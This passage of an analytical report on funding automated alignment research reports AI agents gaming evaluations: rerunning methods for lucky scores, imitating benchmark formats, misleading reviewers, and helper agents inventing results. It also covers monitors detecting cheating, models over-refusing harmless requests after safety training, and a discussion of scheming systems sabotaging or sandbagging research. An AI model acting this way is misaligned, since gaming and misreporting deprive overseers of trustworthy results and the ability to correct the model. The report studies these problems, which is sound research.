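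These figures exclude GPU costs, which add little in the main experiment. There, 150 methods at half an hour each take 75 GPU-hours of training, or $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, plus whatever the evaluations cost.

Research on larger models shifts the cost toward experiments, which would make up most of what a funder pays. In a second experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight GPUs. That comes to about 16,000 GPU-hours per model, or $48,000 at the same assumed price, compared with about $8,000 for the agents' inference.

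The $960 also excludes pay for the people who prepared the benchmarks. If checking one item took three minutes, which is a guess, checking 50 items for each of five benchmarks would take 12.5 hours and cost about $1,900, about twice the agents' bill. That estimate covers only checking the benchmarks, which other researchers had already built.

### Where the curves flatten

On average over the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run and gained the other 20% over the remaining three quarters. An attempt in the first quarter therefore raised the best score about 12 times as much, on average, as a later one.

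Within a single problem, returns to AI labour fell at least as fast as a logarithmic curve implies. A score that grew with the logarithm of the number of attempts would reach 72% of its final value after the first quarter of 150 attempts, while one that grew with the square root would reach 50%. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a score that cannot exceed 100% must level off eventually.

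The score for the week-long runs combines ten safety dimensions. A score of 20 could mean, for example, that all ten improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

| Best score after | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| One day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Three days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| Seven days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, almost 80% of the week's progress came on the first day. Progress on the larger model lasted longer, with its score nearly doubling between the first day and the third. The best method for it came 80 hours before the end of the week, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Those last 80 hours used around $3,800 of inference and 7,700 GPU-hours.

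The agents had not run out of ways to raise the score, though. On the smaller model, they found a method that scored 48, more than twice the winner's score. The researchers' rules excluded it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed the checks on that model, 69 failed at least partly for this reason. The curve flattened where further gains in safety would have made the model less helpful, and the agents did not find a way round that in a week, even with more AI labour. Chen and colleagues point out that one may still exist.

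Safety as measured by Petri may level off sooner than benchmark scores. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the untrained model had a Petri score of 8.7, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced it to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. If this pattern is general, the agents spent much of their time on benchmark gains that hardly made the models safer.

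Chen and colleagues leave this question open, because four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle it. Above a certain point, higher benchmark scores may mean little. The small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them. Or the returns may have continued, but too slowly for such a small test to detect.

### Many attempts at the same idea

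The agents' proposals became more alike over time. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The jailbreak teams that started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, their proposals were about as uniform as a set with 92% from one family of methods and 8% from another.

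Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes a similar result in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. When the team repeated a run on hidden triggers in language models, the new agents tried equivalent strategies. Copies of one AI model evidently don't work as independently as separate researchers would, so a funder who pays for fifty copies instead of five should not expect ten times as many ideas.

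This uniformity may not be harmful. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. On two failures, the agents switched to a different training method once it performed better, so they weren't simply stuck. Settling on a good method and refining it may be a sensible way to use 48 hours.

The danger is that the agents settle on the wrong kind of method. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the researchers restricted one team to plain fine-tuning on example answers, with complete freedom over the data. That team proposed hundreds of methods, more than any other team, but closed only 4.5% of the gap. A second team could also add a term to the training objective that pulls the model's answers towards those of a frozen copy of itself. It closed 18.7%, and the unrestricted team closed 26.4%. These were single runs on one failure, but the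 difference is large.

Funders can get some variety in ideas by asking for it. In two further runs, an AI judge let through only ideas it rated as surprising, and the scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### What the automatic checks let through

The capability check was weak. It consisted of 300 questions on college-level knowledge, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. A method failed only if its confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

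Many of the reported methods came close to that limit. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. For reward hacking, where the agents had their highest score, the model's school maths score also fell by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each instruction-following score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues concede that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

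They kept the check small because it had to run after every attempt. A much larger test of only the ten reported methods would add little to the cost and would answer the question properly.

Detected cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong experiment. An AI monitor read the logs of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about what a method did. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

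The true number could be higher, since the monitor can only find cases that show up in the logs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions when it misbehaves, though later models may not.

### A frontier model as the patient

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could only write training data, not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

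This result is more encouraging than the one production trial in the weak-to-strong experiment, which found no measurable gain. Anthropic says the training, which took only about 2,400 examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures and because the agent optimised directly for Petri, the audit that supplied its final score. Petri had been an independent test for the smaller models, but it could not be one here.

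The trial also provides little evidence on whether weak models can align much stronger ones, because the two models were similarly capable. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. No one has tested whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through.

### A test built from one example

If good measures are the scarce input, an agent that makes its own would be valuable. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what caused the failure and generates more queries that should provoke it, along with harmless look-alikes. It holds out some types of query for testing. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly (30 times in the main experiments), adjusting the settings and the mix of data after each round. The goal was a failure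 rate below 5% with no more than a 1% loss on capability benchmarks. That is far stricter than the check on the ten failures, although the benchmark scores had margins of error of more than 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried it on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ended with a sycophancy failure rate of 5.3% on queries the agent had set aside. Its score on an outside sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests differ in more than difficulty, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an agent's own test can clearly overstate the improvement. A score for political neutrality rose from 46% to 70%.

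A Llama model of similar size improved much less, and its sycophancy failure rate fell by little more than 2%. It lost its general abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of the training budget on ordinary data to preserve them. The same amount of AI labour achieved less because the model was more fragile, which a funder could hardly have known in advance.

### Slower experiments and rarer failures

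All of these agents benefited from quick feedback. Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If testing one method took two days instead of less than an hour, five agents running one test each at a time would need 60 days to test 150 methods. Running more tests in parallel would help only with methods that don't build on one another. Alignment research might then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

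Just finding a rare failure can take many attempts. If an attempt to provoke a behaviour succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. An 80% chance of seeing the behaviour takes about 15 attempts if q = 10% and about 160 if q = 1%. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, a September 2026 study of automated alignment testing, Slocum, Palan and colleagues found this pattern when an auditing agent searched for four known kinds of misbehaviour. The rarest accounted for most of the total cost.

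They then added a simple learning step, in which another agent reviewed the failed attempts and suggested new ideas for the next round. This cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of finding the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2. The reduction is useful but smaller than the differences in rarity that testers may face. If the same factor applied to a behaviour ten times rarer, finding it with the learning step would still take about 4.5 times as much computing as finding the original behaviour without it.

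In each of these experiments, people could say beforehand what the agents should look for or improve. Even the auditing agent needed a written description of the misbehaviour before it could search for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents and people may both miss the same errors in work that is harder to judge.

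## Research questions that have no score to improve

The agents in the experiments so far had a number to raise or a described behaviour to find, but many research questions offer neither. Kirgis and colleagues gave two such questions to AI agents, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's human authors then review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

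Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In one, a team that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute studied whether a language model's persona can be treated as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that sounds when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone has the correct answers, but stays quiet when the data change harmlessly.

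Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate GPU budget. It could use the web, start helper agents, and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted what would go wrong had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

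The reviewers rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, trained models on text typical of each, and measured each trait largely by counting words typical of it. The reviewer called this measure potentially circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. That paper's reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

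According to the logs, each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it after a weak negative result. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. Its AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, raising many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. Both agents responded to such reviews mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

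The most telling result for a funder may be that the agents spent only about $1,000 to $1,200 of their $3,000, even though they could see the balance and were instructed to use it. A larger grant would therefore not have bought any more research.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent had the opposite problem and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, so it had little left when it began to test one at scale. It did find a real-world dataset with the right kind of change in it, which the first agent had barely used. But its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

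Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the reviews, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case.

### How little two cases can prove

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents like these could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Before the runs, the median collaborator gave an agent a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper. At that rate, two rejections would happen about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the outcome is only a modest reason to lower the estimate.

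The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Only the persona question is about alignment.

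The logs are better evidence than the scores. Agents built on models from two companies, running in different software, made many of the same mistakes, and their papers were far from borderline. It is fair to conclude that agents of mid-2026 had a real weakness in choosing tests and changing direction. It is still unclear how common this weakness is or whether better software would fix it.

### Agents that build their own tests

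Li and colleagues studied the choice of tests directly by having Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, build benchmarks for AI research agents. In each of ten rounds, Muse Spark wrote ten tasks with grading rules, other AI agents tried to solve them, and an AI judge checked the benchmark's quality. The judge was necessary because broken or impossible tasks also produce low scores. Muse Spark then revised the hardest version that had passed every check.

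The amount of human direction made a large difference. One benchmark tested whether an AI can tell if authors have properly answered a peer reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building it, scored 83 out of 100 when a person had described the goal in one sentence, and 66 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. Opus 5 scored 98 on the benchmark that the agent made without any direction. People could also help when work stalled. On a benchmark about hidden bugs, three instructions on how to build the tasks brought Muse Spark's own score down to 64, compared with 88 in a copy of the run that continued without help.

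This looks like the reverse of the weak-to-strong experiment, where vague directions helped and detailed ones did harm, and of the ten alignment failures, where human ideas made no measurable difference. A plausible explanation is that agents can use a reliable score to recover from a poor start, so detailed instructions mostly hinder them. Without such a score, they have to rely on the specification for guidance.

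The comparison has weaknesses, though. The undirected result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic. The detailed specifications came with curated sources, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the sources.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI systems can locate cheating in 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research. In 41 of the logs an agent had cheated, and in the other 128 a model had inserted cheating into an honest log. The median log had 264 commands, one of which was cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of the cheating commands on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, which screened the agents' code in the experiment on ten failures, found 55%. That screening was a different task, so the miss rate doesn't carry over, but it is a reason to doubt that a low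 count of detected cheating means little cheating occurred. Every log in the benchmark contained cheating, so the results don't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

Building a good benchmark takes a different skill from running experiments on it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) uses this difference to divide up the field. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once that is settled. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Claude Sonnet 5 did direct work when it wrote training data to repair an early version of Opus 4.8.

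Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments. By that definition, most of what people contributed to the scored experiments was conceptual.

He sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because it requires nearly the same skills as making AI more capable and AI companies will probably automate it anyway. He thinks it matters more to have good measurements ready when that happens. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no clear signal of progress. But he thinks automating it would nearly solve the whole problem, since the resulting systems could prepare the automation of everything else.

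Developers might know more about how to train an aligned system than about how to measure alignment. In that case, following their best guess about training could produce a better system than raising the best available score.

If conceptual research is both the most valuable kind to automate and the hardest, cheap empirical research might help to automate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for this route. He sorts research by how people can check it: some improves a score, some is what he calls normal science, which people check with experiments or mathematics, and some is conceptual, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity would not count as conceptual, despite its deep ideas, because it made testable predictions.

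Much alignment research is normal science, and people have a good record of judging that. Carlsmith therefore expects AI to automate it sooner. Researchers could then use huge amounts of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a capable model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the model to reproduce those results.
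- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and measure whether AI help lets people find mistakes they would otherwise miss.
- Train a model on easy tasks and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it will behave on tasks they can't.

If a method works on questions with known answers, we have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers are unknown. How much to trust it is uncertain, because experts agree less in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, and Carlsmith concedes that experiments in those fields are harder to run.

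His plan has three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research, including the parts that no experiment can test. The AI systems must not be scheming (secretly working against people to gain power), or people must find a way to get good, safe research from them anyway. There must also be enough time, data, computing power and staff.

The conditions depend on one another. A scheming system could sabotage research in ways designed to pass review, hold back its best work, or behave well in the experiments meant to show how it generalises. Evaluation that would catch honest mistakes might miss this. Money helps most with the last condition, but it can't buy more time, and alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research for a model to learn from.

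The persona question is a useful test because it was normal science by Carlsmith's definition. The human reviewer saw clearly that the paper was bad, and the AI reviewers saw it to some extent, which supports Carlsmith's claim that people can judge such work. But the agent still failed, so being able to judge the work was not enough. The successes on scored problems are evidence about the easiest of his categories, but his route starts from AI systems that do normal science as well as the best human researchers.

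### Cheap execution and the price of judgement

If agents can carry out research but are bad at choosing what to work on, people who choose well should become more valuable. Africa (2026) argues this in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* and applies it to funding. Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute and later reviewed the persona paper for Kirgis and colleagues, so his essay and that review are not independent evidence.

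He divides research into four categories. Category A is carrying out a clear specification, and B is open-ended technical work within a field. C is turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as by defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it. D is deciding which directions matter. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over almost all of A within 6 to 12 months. For C, he expected AI to be a useful brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling what people achieve, but did not expect a larger change within 18 months. The engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment fits his forecast for A.

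Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at C, since three of the five explicitly lack the right precise questions. When carrying out an idea takes little work, each good question leads to more finished research. He concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and instead pay for B and C, researchers with good judgement, and tools that let those researchers direct more work.

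How far to follow him depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and judgement. In the formula from the first section, one more unit of judgement is worth (A/J)^(1/σ) times as much as one more unit of AI labour, where A is the amount of AI labour, J is the amount of judgement and σ is the elasticity. If there is a hundred times as much AI labour as judgement, this ratio is 10,000 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 10 at an elasticity of 2. A researcher at $150 an hour costs about 38 times as much as an agent at $4. If an hour of each counts as one unit, the next dollar should go to people in the first case and to agents in the second. With the $22 agents of the weak-to-strong experiment, the price ratio is only about 7, so the next dollar should go to people in both cases.

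This calculation assumes that a funder can hire good judgement at $150 an hour, but a talent bottleneck prevents that. If funders all follow Africa's advice, they may mostly bid up the pay of the same few people. His argument is stronger if the money brings more such people into the field. He expects mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists to become much more productive as AI takes over technical work, and some of them could move into alignment. Cutting off implementation work is also risky, because junior researchers often learn judgement by doing it. Africa has low confidence that the field should hire large numbers of people with good taste.

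Kapoor and Narayanan, two of Kirgis's co-authors, make a similar point about AI research as a whole in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If judgement takes half of a project's time, making everything else a hundred times faster doesn't quite double the pace, which is the same limit as in the first section's example of complements. If judgement takes only a tenth, the same speedup makes the project about nine times faster. So AI labour could be a very good purchase even if no model ever learns judgement, provided the research needs little of it.

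### Can models learn judgement?

The strongest reply to Africa is that models may acquire good judgement too. He takes this seriously. Such judgement might be a product of reasoning and search, in which case a general advance in reasoning could produce it suddenly.

Some evidence supports the reply. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models, with 8 billion parameters, that learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. They outperformed frontier models at this task, and some of the skill carried over to other fields. Agents could use such predictions to avoid wasted experiments. But the small models chose between two given ideas, and a benchmark supplied the right answer, whereas nobody has a comparable supply of right answers about which definition of deception captures the real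 danger.

A second hopeful sign is that the AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts. If these reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their verdicts. But the reviewers saw no good papers in that experiment, so they may reject everything.

Other results are less encouraging. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work of human research communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that the communities cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. In blinded reviews, experts gave the worst ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper, which is evidence against the explanation that the models scored low because they had found good ideas that people had missed.

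Zhong and colleagues found that the models could identify the topics and methods a community works on, but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also produced good hypotheses but failed to turn them into good studies. Africa's advice may therefore put too much weight on people who set broad directions and too little on people who can work out a convincing experiment.

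A small test on alignment papers suggests that newer models may not solve this by themselves. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026), models read a paper's main finding and had up to 64 attempts to guess its other experiments. Between them, the models found all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well on average as the newer Fable 5 on all four papers. The test can't rank the models because it used only four papers and had wide margins of error, and Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 might have affected its results. A good plan can also differ from the one the human authors chose.

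These results suggest that models can learn to judge research where past outcomes supply the right answers, and that in 2026 they were still well behind people at judging other research. The results don't show that this gap will last, and Africa's forecast runs only to September 2027.

### Where the next dollar goes

| Kind of work | If good judgement stays scarce | If models learn it |
|---|---|---|
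| Empirical, with a score | New tests are worth more than longer runs | Agents make the tests, and computing power keeps buying progress |
| Empirical, without a score | People must direct the agents, or the money achieves little | Computing power buys whole projects |
| Conceptual | People, at a rising price | Training data and benchmarks first, then computing power |
| Direct | Computing power, wherever people can say what to look for | Computing power, as far as people trust the systems doing the work |

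The two views differ least on empirical work that can be scored. Neither gives a reason to pay people mainly to write experiment code, and both imply that good tests are valuable today. Carlsmith's argument also supports spending the computing power on problems whose solutions improve evaluation, because better evaluation could make later conceptual work cheaper to automate.

They differ most on conceptual research. If Africa is right, a funder should look for able people and accept that each further one will cost more. If models can learn judgement, it may be better to fund what would teach them. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting training data, building benchmarks of conceptual skill and designing software that gets better research out of existing models. A funder can partly do both, because the training data would have to come from experienced researchers. Paying them to record why they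 chose one definition or experiment over another would produce research now and examples for a model later, but it would also take some of the scarce time the funder is trying to save.

Direct work can require access that funders don't have. For example, auditing a commercial model's training data requires the company's permission, so a philanthropic funder could pay for the AI labour and still be unable to carry out the audit.

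## What it costs to check machine-made work

In the scored experiments, a program graded each attempt, so people had little left to check. Most research has no such program, so somebody has to read it, perhaps repeat part of it, and decide whether to believe it. That person's time costs money even when an agent did the research for almost nothing.

### The price of one sound result

Let g be the cost of producing one candidate result, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of candidates that survive the check. On average, a funder has to pay for 1/p candidates to get one sound result, so

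cost of one sound result = (g + v) / p

Suppose producing a candidate result (g) costs $22, the price of an agent-hour in the weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose also that checking it (v) takes an expert four hours at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues pay human researchers, for a total of $600. If half the candidates survive the check, each sound result costs $622/0.5, or $1,244. Making the agents free would only lower that to $1,200. Keeping the agents at $22 and replacing the expert with a $5 machine check would lower it to $54.

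The four hours and the 50% are made up, but whenever v is far larger than g, making the agents cheaper saves very little, while raising p saves a lot. If 70% of candidates passed the check instead of 50%, a funder could spend about $270 to produce each one, twelve times as much as before, and still pay no more per sound result. Where checking is expensive, funders may do better to buy fewer, more carefully made candidates.

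Cheap agents can make sound results more expensive. If producing candidates costs nothing, people have little reason to hold back weak ones, so p may fall. At p = 0.1, a sound result costs $6,000 even with free agents, almost five times the original price.

The best argument for slower diminishing returns was that funders can buy AI labour at a flat price. In this formula, the flat price applies only to g. The same scarce people still check the work, and if demand doubled the price of their time, a sound result would cost $2,444.

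### When the check makes mistakes

The formula assumes a perfect check, which passes every sound result and rejects every faulty one. Real checks make both kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of sound candidates that pass and f the share of faulty candidates that pass. A sound result then costs (g + v)/(p·s), and the share of accepted results that are sound is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a $5 machine check accepts 90% of sound candidates and 30% of faulty ones. If half of 100 candidates are sound, it accepts 45 sound ones and 15 faulty ones. Each accepted sound result costs only $60, but a quarter of the accepted results are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 candidates are sound, a check with the same pass rates accepts 9 sound ones and 27 faulty ones, so three-quarters of the accepted results are wrong.

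Whether the machine check saves money overall depends on how much damage a wrong result does. A $600 expert check might also pass 90% of sound candidates but only 5% of faulty ones. If half the candidates are sound, the expert check costs $1,382 per sound result and lets through one faulty result for every 18 sound ones, compared with one for every three with the machine check. The expert check is cheaper overall if a wrong result does more than about $4,800 of damage. A failed follow-up study might cost less than that, but a false belief that a widely used model is safe could cost far more.

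### Twice as much code at one company

Software companies have already run into the problem of checking machine-made work, and they keep good records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the product.

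| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

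The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, but the median reviewer continued to comment on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

Multiplying the shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. This is roughly what would happen if each person could give only a fixed amount of careful attention.

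The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, called reverts, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost reviews may never have caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, since reverts don't capture unnoticed faults or code that has become harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

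He and colleagues call their estimates of the productivity gain an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on the tools, and had many newer code repositories, where the gains were largest. The raw doubling also includes a company-wide trend. When they compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a gain of about 46% to AI. Their other methods gave estimates of about 14% or more.

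The cost of producing each pull request did not fall, either. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spread over 44 pull requests, $856 is about $19 each, not counting the developer's own time.

A software company finds many faults after release, when programs crash or customers complain, and can then undo the change. An alignment group could not safely rely on finding faults this way. If a faulty study leads the group to believe a model is honest, the mistake may have no visible consequences until the model deceives someone about something important.

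### From written code to released software

One company might be unusual, but a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a similar loss between production and finished work. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier.

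Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. This estimate is more relevant to a safety funder than Whitfill and Wu's. It is also very low. In the first section's formula, an elasticity of 0.25 would cap output at about 1.26 times its starting level, compared with 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

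A count of releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more or better changes than it used to. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly, but they looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

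Checking also can't account for all of the lost output, because people still have to decide what to build and when to release it, which is closer to research judgement than to verification. The estimate covers tools from 2022 to 2026, and later tools may take over more of the human stages.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

Machine-made research can be hard to check even in mathematics, which ought to be the easiest case because a proof is either valid or not. OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

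In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The set included 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Many of OpenAI's AI-generated math papers came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a version. That roughly fits OpenAI's statement, relayed in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, that it had published about half the results without full verification.

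OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the sign error, whereas Fakti reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems. If outsiders found the error first, that would reflect worse on OpenAI's own checks.

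About 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn or revised. This is a minimum for the share with faults, because nobody could have read them all closely in so short a time. No one seems to have published a count of the manuscripts that outside mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about those without a Lean version.

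Poor writing makes checking slower, and even a correct result contributes little if the people who could use it give up reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

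Checking all 722 manuscripts at four hours each would take almost 2,900 hours and cost about $430,000 at $150 an hour. A full working week each seems more realistic for a new proof in a specialised field, and would bring the total to about 16 working years and $4.3 million.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If that means at least 2,000, the model solved at most about 16% of what it tried. A human checker faces a different p, because the model or the company had already discarded the failures, presumably at a low cost per problem. A system that filters out its own failures saves far more expert time than one that submits everything.

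### How long one proof took to check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model needed about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

People were much slower. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the episode, notes that by 20 September no outsider seemed to have announced an audit of the Lean code. Such an audit would check that the code runs on a clean machine, relies on no improper assumptions, and states the problem mathematicians had posed.

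On 6 October, four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) traces one discrepancy to an estimate in a lemma, a small result that helps to prove a larger one. The Lean versions also often place stricter conditions on the functions involved than the written proof does. A theorem with stricter conditions applies to fewer cases, so the computer had checked a weaker statement than the one people were reading.

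The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn why the theorem is true have been studying a text that the computer never verified, and at the end of October they were still trying to follow it.

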